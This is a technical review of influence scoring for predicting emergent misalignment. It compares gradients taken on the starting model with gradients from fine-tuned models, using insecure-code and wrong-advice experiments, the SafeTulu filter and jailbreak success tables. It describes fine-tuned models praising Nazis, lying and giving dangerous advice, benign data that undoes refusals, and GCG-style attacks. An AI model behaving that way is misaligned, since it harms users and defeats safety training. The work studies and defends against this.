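# Predicting emergent misalignment from gradients: scoring data on the starting model or along the training run

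## Emergent misalignment, influence scores and the point at which they are measured

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, on narrow bad data from an unrelated domain. For example, a model fine-tuned on careless Python may give dangerous medical advice. To find out which training examples are responsible, researchers compute influence scores, which estimate how much training on one example raises or lowers a chosen behaviour. Most of these scores come from gradients, which depend on the model's current weights, so the same example can get one score on the starting model, before fine-tuning, and a different one on the finished model. Only the score on the starting model is available early enough to keep an example out of the first run.

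### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding conversations in which the user wants help with a Python task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without being asked for one or mentioning it. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, list praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice as examples. The rate of misbehavior depends a good deal on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions the original team chose after the fact, and that the rate on the 48 pre-registered questions was 6%.

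The experiment had two controls. The secure-code set pairs the same user prompts with secure code. The educational set keeps the insecure answers word for word, but the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set produced broad misalignment, so training on code is not enough to cause it, and the effect of insecure code depends on the user's request. Betley and colleagues guessed that the educational request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

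Training on the educational control set can also produce misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that set and worded the test questions to resemble the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, against almost none with the standard wording. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. For GPT-4o trained on the educational set, the rewording had little effect (0.3%).

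The effect also replicates inconsistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. Schreiber and Goldstein used a stricter test, which required a significant gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model on two random seeds. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models passed, both with more than 200 billion parameters. This is a problem for gradient research, which needs access to the weights and usually uses smaller models. However, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, among those where the original effect was strongest. Other researchers change the data instead. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues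 (2026) train on wrong career, car and educational advice, and get a misalignment rate of around 45% from the career advice in a model of only 7 billion parameters.

### Why a content filter can miss the data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) includes one of the insecure-code examples. The user asks for a script that fetches alerts from a web address, using a template that first checks the address against an allow-list. The assistant fills in the allow-list with the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. An unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so the check, though it looks sensible, also accepts evil-mycompany.com, a domain an attacker could register.

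The insecure-code dataset contains no slurs, threats or illegal requests, so a toxicity filter has no reason to flag it. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Gradient* that data which erodes a model's safety often looks benign, so filters and AI judges that go by content struggle to flag it. The answers in the educational control are identical to the insecure ones, so any filter that reads only the answers must grade the two sets alike, although only the insecure set leads to misalignment on ordinary questions. A code-security scanner might well do better on this dataset, but its operator would have to know beforehand to look for insecure code.

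This does not hold for every dataset that causes emergent misalignment. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, labels Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice examples as unsafe. For such data, the open question is which bad examples cause most of the misalignment.

### What one gradient step does to the target

Reddy and colleagues look for a signal in how an example changes the model, regardless of its text. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\ell(\theta, z)$ the loss on a training example $z$. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the example's answer. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, which makes the answer in $z$ more probable.

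To compute a gradient for the behaviour under investigation, researchers collect a target set of responses that represent it. Reddy and colleagues asked each finished model free-form, non-coding questions, had an AI judge review the responses and kept only the clearly misaligned ones. Paulo and colleagues kept both good and bad responses. They sampled ten answers per question and weighted each by how far its alignment score was above or below that question's average, so aligned and misaligned answers count with opposite signs. This largely cancels out whatever all the answers have in common, such as being in English.

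In the simple case, let $L_T(\theta)$ be the average loss over a target set $T$ of harmful answers. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$ (the step size), gives new weights $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$. For a small step, the change in the target loss is close to the target gradient times the change in the weights:

$$L_T(\theta') - L_T(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_T(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

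If the dot product on the right is positive, the step lowers the loss on the harmful answers, so the model becomes more likely to give them. If it is negative, the model becomes less likely to give them. Training on code about web addresses can therefore make a remark about Nazis more likely, even if the two texts don't resemble each other, as long as training on either would move the weights in similar directions.

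The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the step size. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the approximation on a digit-recognition network with 240,000 weights and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. This supports the approximation, but the network was far smaller than a modern language model. Most language models also train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients, so the actual step does not point along the raw gradient. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, corrects for this by comparing the target gradient with the Adam update that each training example would cause, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains.

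The dot product grows with the length of the gradients as well as with their agreement in direction, so an example with an unusually large gradient can come out on top through size alone. The cosine form divides the lengths out:

$$\cos(z, T) = \frac{\nabla L_T(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta, z)}{\lVert \nabla L_T(\theta) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(\theta, z) \rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, but it no longer predicts the size of the change in loss, because it ignores gradient size and a larger gradient moves the model further. This report calls both forms gradient similarity.

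### The classical influence function

The one-step argument concerns the effect of training on $z$ now. The classical influence function estimates a different quantity, the change in the target loss if $z$ had never been in the training set. Statisticians worked it out for simple models decades ago, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). With $n$ training examples and final weights $\hat\theta$, it reads:

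$$I(z, T) = \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L_T(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to every pair of weights. It describes how sharply the loss surface curves in each direction. A positive $I$ means the target loss would have been higher without $z$, so $z$ supported the behaviour.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing $z$ makes the sum nonzero, so the weights move to a new minimum nearby. They move less in directions where the loss curves sharply and more where it is flat. Multiplying the missing gradient by $H^{-1}$ converts it into this displacement, and taking the dot product with the target gradient converts the displacement into a change in loss. If the loss curved equally in all directions,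 the formula would reduce to the plain dot product of the two gradients times a constant.

This assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is convex, curving upwards in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that deep networks generally violate both assumptions. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, but there is often no ground truth for tuning it. They also cite Bae and colleagues' finding that influence functions on deep models approximate the effect of a little further training near the final weights better than the effect of retraining from the beginning.

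Scoring data is therefore not fully justified at either end of a fine-tuning run. On the starting model, the one-step argument holds only for the first step. The balance-of-forces argument applies to the finished model but requires training to have reached a minimum, which can hardly be assumed for a run like that of Paulo and colleagues, a single pass over 5,900 examples.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers either approximate it or drop it. Reddy and colleagues drop it, reasoning that they only need to rank examples. I don't think that reason is enough on its own, because $H^{-1}$ stretches some directions more than others and can change the ranking. The results of Paulo and colleagues are a better reason to drop it. They compared an approximate Hessian (EK-FAC) with plain cosine similarity and found that the approximation did only slightly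 better.

### LoRA, and the four places to take a score

Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each of the model's original weight matrices $W$ and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product, times a fixed scale, is added to $W$. Schreiber and Goldstein use a rank of 32, as do Paulo and colleagues. At that rank, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million frozen entries and about 262,000 trainable ones. Paulo and colleagues compute gradients only for the adapter weights, $B$ and $A$. $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the adapter's first gradient is a random low-dimensional projection of the gradient for the full matrix.

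Let $s_t(z)$ be the gradient similarity between $z$ and the target set with both gradients taken at the weights $\theta_t$, after $t$ steps of fine-tuning. There are four places to take a score:

- On the starting model, $s_0(z)$, which requires no fine-tuning.
- On the finished model, $s_{\text{end}}(z)$, as Paulo and colleagues do.
- As a sum over saved checkpoints, $\sum_i \eta_i \, s_{t_i}(z)$, with each term weighted by the learning rate at that point; TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, works this way.
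- Stage by stage, with $s_{t_1}(z)$, $s_{t_2}(z)$ and so on kept apart, so that an example which pushes towards the behaviour early and away from it late does not average out to nothing.

Scoring data on the starting model and scoring it along the training run can give different results if gradients change direction during fine-tuning. They could, especially if misalignment arrives late or abruptly, as some studies report. *LESS* (Xia et al., 2024) made an early comparison of the two approaches on ordinary capabilities. It selected training data using gradients from off-the-shelf Llama 2 models, and again using gradients from LoRA models first trained on a random 5% of the data. The off-the-shelf selections led to scores of 46.7 and 47.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the selection made after this warm-up led to a score of 50.2. The warm-up selection also used Adam updates instead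 of raw gradients, which may explain part of the gap.

The target set and the weights used to compute gradients can come from different points in training. Reddy and colleagues also computed gradients on starting models, but for harmful answers that fine-tuned models had written. A developer who has not yet fine-tuned a model has no such answers and must find a substitute.

The question is whether ranking examples, or groups of examples, by $s_0$ agrees with ranking them by their true effect. The true effect of an example or group is the change in the finished model's rate of misaligned answers when the model is retrained without it. Agreement between $s_0$ and the score on the finished model would be weaker evidence, since both are estimates and could be wrong in the same way.

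### Two yardsticks

AUC is the way to grade a score that takes less compute. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example from labelled data scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the good examples tend to score higher. Reddy and colleagues compute it for the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples from the original experiment. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the AUC is 0.431 before the insecure-code training and 0.865 after it.

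AUC measures how well a score separates insecure examples from the rest, and it counts every insecure example equally. A score could get a perfect AUC just by detecting insecure code and still be useless for identifying which insecure examples contribute most to emergent misalignment.

A retraining test measures the effect of training examples directly. The experimenter removes or keeps examples according to their scores, trains again and measures the behaviour. Testing one example at a time is usually impractical because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd count, it takes $n+1$ training runs for $n$ examples, before any repeats to average out the randomness of training. Experimenters therefore remove examples in groups. Paulo and colleagues cut 20% of the data at a time and train twelve models for each cut, with different seeds and data orders. The result applies to the whole group and can't simply be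 divided among its members, because related examples often have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

The two yardsticks can disagree, and Paulo and colleagues have a case where they do. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for influence scores with the EK-FAC Hessian. By AUC it should be no contest. Yet when they filtered by each score and retrained, WildGuard had no advantage. (Their account wavers here: it has WildGuard changing the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC does, and a sentence later has EK-FAC filtering better.)

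When the training set contains only bad career advice, there are no good examples to compare with, so an AUC for separating good from bad can't be computed. Retraining on subsets of the data still produced large differences in misalignment. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Filtering by WildGuard's ranking had much less effect. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

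## The case for scoring data on the model before fine-tuning

Only the starting model is available for scoring data before any training has happened. Scoring on it also lets a team reuse one set of scores across several training runs, check new data before merging it into a larger mixture, and find out what would cause misalignment without training a misaligned model.

All of that matters little if the early scores are wrong. The main theoretical reason to trust them is that fine-tuning usually changes a large network only slightly. If the weights barely move, the gradients may barely change, and then the first step of training shows what the later steps will do.

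### From the first step to the whole run

The one-step approximation extends to a whole run by addition. Suppose training takes one example $z_t$ at a time, for $N$ steps of plain gradient descent. The change in the target loss is then roughly

$$L_T(\theta_N) - L_T(\theta_0) \approx -\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \eta_t \, \nabla L_T(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$$

If neither gradient changes during the run, each term equals $-\eta_t \, s_0(z_t)$, where $s_0$ is the dot product of the two gradients on the starting model. At a constant learning rate, $s_0$ would then rank the examples by how much each contributed to the harmful behaviour. Scoring them on saved checkpoints as well would take more compute and add no information.

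*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) describes two conditions that must hold for scoring data on the starting model to work. The first, linearization, is that each training step changes the model's output $f$ by about as much as the gradient predicts. The second, fixed features, is that the gradient of the output, $\nabla f$, is about the same after training as before. Together, the paper calls these conditions kernel behaviour, after the neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products between the gradients of $f$ on different inputs.

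The second condition concerns the gradient of the output, while influence scores use the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is $\nabla f$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and that derivative shrinks as the model learns. For a language model, the derivative with respect to the correct next token's logit has size 1 minus the token's predicted probability. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.95 during training, the derivative shrinks from 0.9 to 0.05. The token's contribution to the loss gradient through that logit is then 18 times smaller, even though $\nabla f$ hasn't changed.

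Surprising examples therefore keep changing the model for longer than easy ones. Near-duplicates reduce each other's effect, since learning one makes the other less surprising. The score $s_0$ captures neither effect. In a near-linear run, a researcher can calculate both from the starting gradients, but this requires a regression on all the examples together instead of one dot product per example. So the near-linear argument supports using starting gradients more strongly than it supports the simple scores usually computed from them.

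### How often fine-tuning is near-linear

Malladi and colleagues tested for kernel behaviour on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and 8 of the tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. The test for linearization was fairly lenient, since the linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from real fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by hand.

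The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Most of the sentiment tasks passed. Their prompt followed a review with "It was" and a blank, which turned the task into the kind of problem the model was trained on in pretraining. A question-sorting task whose prompt was little more than a colon failed. The theory's explanation is that the better the pretrained network already is at a task, the less it has to change.

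Whether early gradients stay valid may depend on training settings, such as the learning rate, as well as on the data. On a news-sorting task, a classifier built from the starting gradients did about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, yet the fine-tuning was not near-linear. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved the task, but the best-scoring run used a larger one. Their theory for Adam also covers only early training, when each update is close to the sign of the gradient.

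Larger models look more linear in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024). Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve language models of up to 8 billion parameters on random subsets of tasks, and the weights moved by no more than about 0.25% on average (0.19% with LoRA). Over most of that range, the squared relative error of the linear approximation was at or below about $10^{-3}$. For the largest weight changes it was typically $5 \times 10^{-3}$, or an error of about 7% in the output.

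However, Li and colleagues measured this from a model already trained on all the tasks together. A run that begins close to where it will end is likely to be near-linear, but a developer screening data before any training doesn't have a model that is already close to that endpoint.

They also found that plain gradient similarity was a poor predictor of loss after fine-tuning. They split Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, into 38 tasks. For pairs of tasks, the cosine between the average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after fine-tuning on both. A logistic regression on the gradients estimated fine-tuning results to within about 1%. This fits the point about regression above, although the regression had the benefit of gradients from the model already trained on all the tasks.

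A developer could also keep the run near-linear by penalizing distance from the starting model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$ to the training loss. Without the penalty, the paper's upper bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to training time. With the penalty, that bound levels off, but the bound on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation still grows.

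Experiments with LoRA on RoBERTa-base tested this. On a grammar task, a penalty of $\lambda = 10$ cut the distance travelled from 0.96 to 0.35. The KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the real and linearised models' predictions fell from 0.21 to 0.14, and accuracy barely changed. On a sentiment task, the same penalty reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.43, but some weaker penalties increased it slightly.

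None of these three studies looked at misalignment. An instruction-tuned model can already write Python, so by Malladi and colleagues' reasoning, insecure code might require only a mild adaptation. But a model that starts praising Nazis has changed a great deal, and it isn't obvious that a near-linear fine-tuning run can produce such a change.

### Picking out benign data that breaks refusals

The practical evidence for early scores is better than the theory might suggest. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused almost every harmful request in their test. They filtered openly harmful examples out of ordinary instruction datasets by keyword, then looked for the remaining examples that would undo those refusals after fine-tuning on them.

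They took ten requests for help with illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They averaged the gradients of the harmful answers into one anchor, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and those of the safe answers into another, $g_{\text{safe}}$. An example with gradient $g(z)$ then gets the score

$$g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

All gradients come from the starting model. He et al. normalise them, because raw gradients favoured short answers, and compute the loss only on the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model will refuse.

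Next they fine-tuned the model on 100 examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it gave fully harmful answers to 13.0% of the requests. With the 100 highest-scoring examples, the rate was 66.5%, about the same as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from a second method, which compares the model's hidden states instead of its gradients and reached 71.0% on Alpaca. On Dolly, another instruction dataset, gradients reached 53.3% and hidden states 31.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the hidden-state ranking was reversed.

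Subtracting the safe anchor was essential. When He and colleagues used only the harmful anchor, the 100 lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the 100 highest-scoring ones, both on Alpaca (53.1% against 46.6%) and on Dolly (47.9% against 4.9%). With both anchors, the rate for the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples was only 3.8%. The subtraction probably helps because harmful and safe answers to the same request have a lot in common, such as their subject, and it cancels what they share.

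Many of the selected examples were requests for lists, such as five exercises to improve concentration. To test whether the format itself was responsible, He et al. rewrote the answers to 100 random examples as lists. Attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. An answer that begins with "1." trains the model to open with something other than an apology, so the score had picked out a real cause that no content filter would flag. The cause is rather shallow, though, since it acts on the first few words of a response.

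The set-up also favoured early scores. Training on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five passes takes only 25 updates, so the model stays close to the point where He and colleagues took the gradients. Larger batches weakened the effect considerably. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest using more checkpoints to find data that is harmful throughout training.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to filter a dataset of realistic size, Tulu 3, a widely used open collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They scored every example on Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model that they had not fine-tuned, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, or about 188,000. They call the remainder SafeTulu. Their targets were 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts with safe and unsafe responses, so they didn't need a misaligned model to write any.

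Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes this affordable by compressing the gradients. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum, over the tokens in the text, of products between two vectors: the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. SimpleLoRIF applies a random projection to both vectors, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix. It then approximates that matrix by a single pair of vectors, $u$ and $v$, so each layer needs 64 stored numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example and a target is

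$$s = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$$

where the primes mark the target's vectors. This equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients. For the filter, Reddy and colleagues group the targets into clusters, and score each training example by its normalised similarity to the nearest cluster centre.

They also compute gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. This cut computing time by about 92%, and scoring all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They chose four blocks by testing how well the scores predicted which maths questions a model would newly get right after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. The evidence for using four blocks is therefore a modest result on maths questions, and they did not check the choice directly on safety data.

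To test the filter, they trained several models on SafeTulu and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. They compared SafeTulu with the full Tulu 3 and with three versions of Tulu 3 missing 20% of the data: a random 20%, the 20% that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated least safe, and the 20% that scored highest on He and colleagues' two-anchor score. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

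| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| AI judge's worst 20% removed | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Top 20% by He and colleagues' score removed | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu has the lowest rate in every column. The paper's claimed reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative drop for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The lead over the next-best filter is clear for Qwen and reasonably clear for the smaller Llama. For Olmo the lead is 5 points, and each rate has a standard error of about 2.4, so it could be partly chance. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, but there it improved on unfiltered training by only 3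 to 7 points.

A model could resist attacks simply by refusing more often, so Reddy and colleagues checked for over-refusal. Compared with training on all of Tulu 3, training on SafeTulu produced about the same amount of over-refusal in Qwen, a little less in both Llama models and slightly more in Olmo. Scores on general knowledge, coding, maths and medicine mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on unfiltered data.

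He and colleagues designed their score to pick out the 100 worst examples, using ten anchor requests from a single category of harm. Reddy and colleagues used it to remove 188,000 examples, with anchors from the much broader SafeRLHF. SafeTulu's better result shows that SimpleLoRIF is better for bulk filtering in this set-up, but it is weak evidence about which score is better at finding a few very harmful examples.

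Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of data removed, using Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows GCG attack success in percent.

| Share removed | Gradient filter | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

Removing more data with the gradient filter keeps helping up to 20%, while with the judge it stops helping after 10%. At 40%, the gradient filter's benefit is gone. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to both filters eventually removing data that supports safety.

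Their breakdown of the removed data suggests that this begins well before 40%. At the 20% setting, the gradient filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two safety subsets of Tulu 3. One of the removed examples they print is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers and subtracts nothing for similarity to safe ones, so a refusal may score highly only because its request concerns the same subject as the unsafe answers. Retraining with those two subsets exempt from the filter would test this, and might improve on SafeTulu.

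SafeTulu's success is also weaker evidence for the near-linear argument than it first appears. That argument concerns a single model whose gradients stay roughly constant during training, but Reddy and colleagues used scores from a small Qwen model to choose data for Llama and Olmo, which have different weights. He and colleagues saw similar transfer: the 100 examples they chose with Llama-2-7B-Chat raised attack success for Gemma-7B-Instruct to 48.8%, compared with 34.2% for random examples. The early scores must reflect some property of the data that holds across models, such as whether an example rewards immediate compliance. That is useful for screening, but it may not extend to behaviour that depends on the details of one model.

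### What the score misses on a fresh LoRA adapter

Neither success used gradients from a LoRA adapter. He et al. fine-tuned all the weights, and SimpleLoRIF computes gradients for the model's own weight matrices. The starting score has another limitation when it is computed on an adapter.

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full weight matrix, $W = W_0 + BA$, leaving out the fixed scale. The chain rule gives the gradients for the two trainable matrices:

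$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G$$

Before training, $B = 0$, so the gradient for $A$ is zero for every example, whatever the text. Only the gradient for $B$ is left, and the score on that layer becomes

$$s_0(z) = \langle G_z A^{\top}, \, G_T A^{\top} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The score therefore sees the full gradient only through $A$, which is still random. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, this squeezes each row of $G$ from 4,096 numbers to 32.

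Random projections approximately preserve dot products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to show that LoRA keeps nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough. At rank 32, with Gaussian entries in $A$, the error in one matrix's cosine has a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{2/32} = 0.25$. The real differences can be much smaller. He and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.05 between list examples and harmful ones, against −0.04 for random examples. The errors partly cancel across an adapter's many matrices, but the ranking still depends somewhat on the random seed used to initialize $A$.

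The zero gradient for $A$ is correct for the first step, when $A$ doesn't move. After that step, $B$ is no longer zero and $A$ begins to train. It turns from its random directions towards ones that suit the data, which changes the input features the adapter can respond to. The starting score contains no information about this part of learning. Taking gradients for the full matrix $W$ removes the dependence on a random $A$, but the score then describes the first step of full fine-tuning and still can't show how $A$ will change.

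### Jailbreak resistance is a different target

The results from He and colleagues and from SafeTulu are about jailbreaks, where someone asks for something harmful and the model complies. Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to innocent questions. SafeTulu's targets were unsafe answers, many of them to harmful requests, and its tests also used harmful requests, so the targets were much the same as what the tests measured. A filter for emergent misalignment has to link training data to behavior that looks unrelated, such as Python code to remarks about Nazis.

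Reddy and colleagues raise this tension because gradients from their starting models did little or nothing to separate insecure code from secure code. They say the link between narrow training data and broad misbehaviour is "more indirect" than the link between training data and general safety loss, so it probably depends more on the particular model and its state.

The reply is plausible. An instruction-tuned model already has to choose between complying and refusing, so a gradient towards compliance can exist from the start and be similar across models. The model may hardly use the connection between careless code and a malicious character until training strengthens it. But Reddy and colleagues offer the reply to explain a result they already had, and they didn't test it. A direct test would use starting-model scores to filter a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment, train the model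 on what is left, and ask it the free-form questions from the original study. SafeTulu's evaluation didn't include those questions.

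## The case for scoring data on the finished model

The case for scoring data on the finished model is that a behaviour's gradient should come from a model that has the behaviour. A starting model rarely shows the behaviour a developer wants to trace. Paulo and colleagues did most of their work with OLMo 3 7B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model. Before training on bad advice, it gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, even to questions meant to draw out harmful answers. After that training, over 40% of its answers were misaligned.

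A developer with the finished model can sample plenty of misaligned answers from it to use as targets, while a developer who has only the starting model must get them from somewhere else, as Reddy and colleagues did for SafeTulu. The choice of weights also matters, because the starting model assigns a low probability to a remark in praise of Nazis for many reasons, including its topic, tone and vocabulary, and the gradient mixes them together. Gradients on the finished model can also reflect any link between careless code and a malicious character that fine-tuning has strengthened.

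Scoring data on the finished model could miss an example that contributed to misalignment in the first fifty updates. By the end of training, the model has already learned from the example, so the example's gradient reflects what the model could still learn from it. Cosine similarity corrects for the gradient having shrunk, but it can't recover its earlier direction. Retraining can test whether this makes the scores unreliable.

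### Retraining on wrong advice

Paulo and colleagues trained on each of their three wrong-advice datasets separately. One pass over the 5,900 examples, in batches of 16, takes about 370 updates. The learning rate rises for the first ten updates and then falls steadily to zero.

They then asked the finished model 44 questions. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. The researchers computed the target gradient from the rated answers, both good and bad. To save memory, they compressed the gradients by random projection. They scored each training example at the last checkpoint, by cosine similarity and by EK-FAC, and checked the scores by retraining.

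The same questions were used to build the target and to measure the result, which could have made the scores look better than they were. But scores built from only 22 of the questions sorted the data about as well when tested on all 44, and scores built from one type of question, such as safety emergencies, also worked on the other types.

The 20% cuts gave results in the same order on the other two datasets as they did on career advice, described earlier. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of updates constant made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't come from shorter training. Ranking the examples by length or by training loss predicted little or nothing.

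Removing the worst fifth of the career advice data lowered misalignment by only about five points. Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. This suggests that the bad advice is highly redundant, so the data left after removing the worst fifth is still far more than enough to cause misalignment. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example while all the others stay, and with this much redundancy that effect is small for nearly every example.

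The choice of examples matters much more when there are few of them. Paulo and colleagues report misalignment of up to 60% from one selection of 5% of the data and only 20% from another. A single pass over 1% of the data (59 examples) had little effect. When they repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the top 1% produced most of the usual misalignment and the bottom 1% produced barely any.

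To check the middle of the ranking, they sorted the data by score, split it into ten equal bins and trained on each bin alone. The most influential bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth of the data, and the least influential bin about 20 points below. The rate generally fell across the whole range, though not at every step from one bin to the next. WildGuard, the harmfulness classifier, also sorted the bins in roughly the right order, but the differences between them were mostly smaller.

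It is less clear which features of the data the scores reflect. One of the ten most influential career examples absurdly tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential is merely unhelpful, recommending a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. An AI judge's ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did.

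Part of the answer may be that some examples teach bad advice of every kind more strongly than others. Training on the least influential 20% also reduced misalignment on career questions themselves, from about 95% to just under 80%. So the score does not measure only how much an example spreads misbehaviour beyond its own domain.

### Why a lower AUC can still make a better filter

In the mixture of half good and half bad advice, removing 20% of the data by EK-FAC score left slightly less misalignment than removing 20% by WildGuard score, despite WildGuard's near-perfect AUC. Half the data is bad, so a 20% cut can remove at most two fifths of the bad examples. A high AUC was not enough because even a perfect one guarantees only that the removed examples are all bad, and doesn't show which of the bad examples are best to remove.

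All the examples at the top of WildGuard's ranking were bad advice, compared with 96% for EK-FAC. Cutting by EK-FAC's ranking therefore removed a little good advice, but this was more than offset because the bad examples it removed caused more misalignment than those WildGuard picked. EK-FAC's lower AUC comes mostly from mistakes in the middle of the ranking, which a 20% cut doesn't reach. A developer who wanted to remove all the bad advice would have to cut through the middle, where WildGuard should do better.

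*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also found that bad examples differ in how much they raise misalignment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half ordinary data and half misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths. They then used the trained model to compute each example's influence. Their main method replaces the gradient of a set of harmful answers with the gradient of a concept, a direction in the model's activations that represents "evil". (Activations, the hidden states in He and colleagues' second method, are the internal values a model computes as it reads a text.) On all four datasets, filtering by this score changed the model's evilness more than filtering by ordinary influence functions did.

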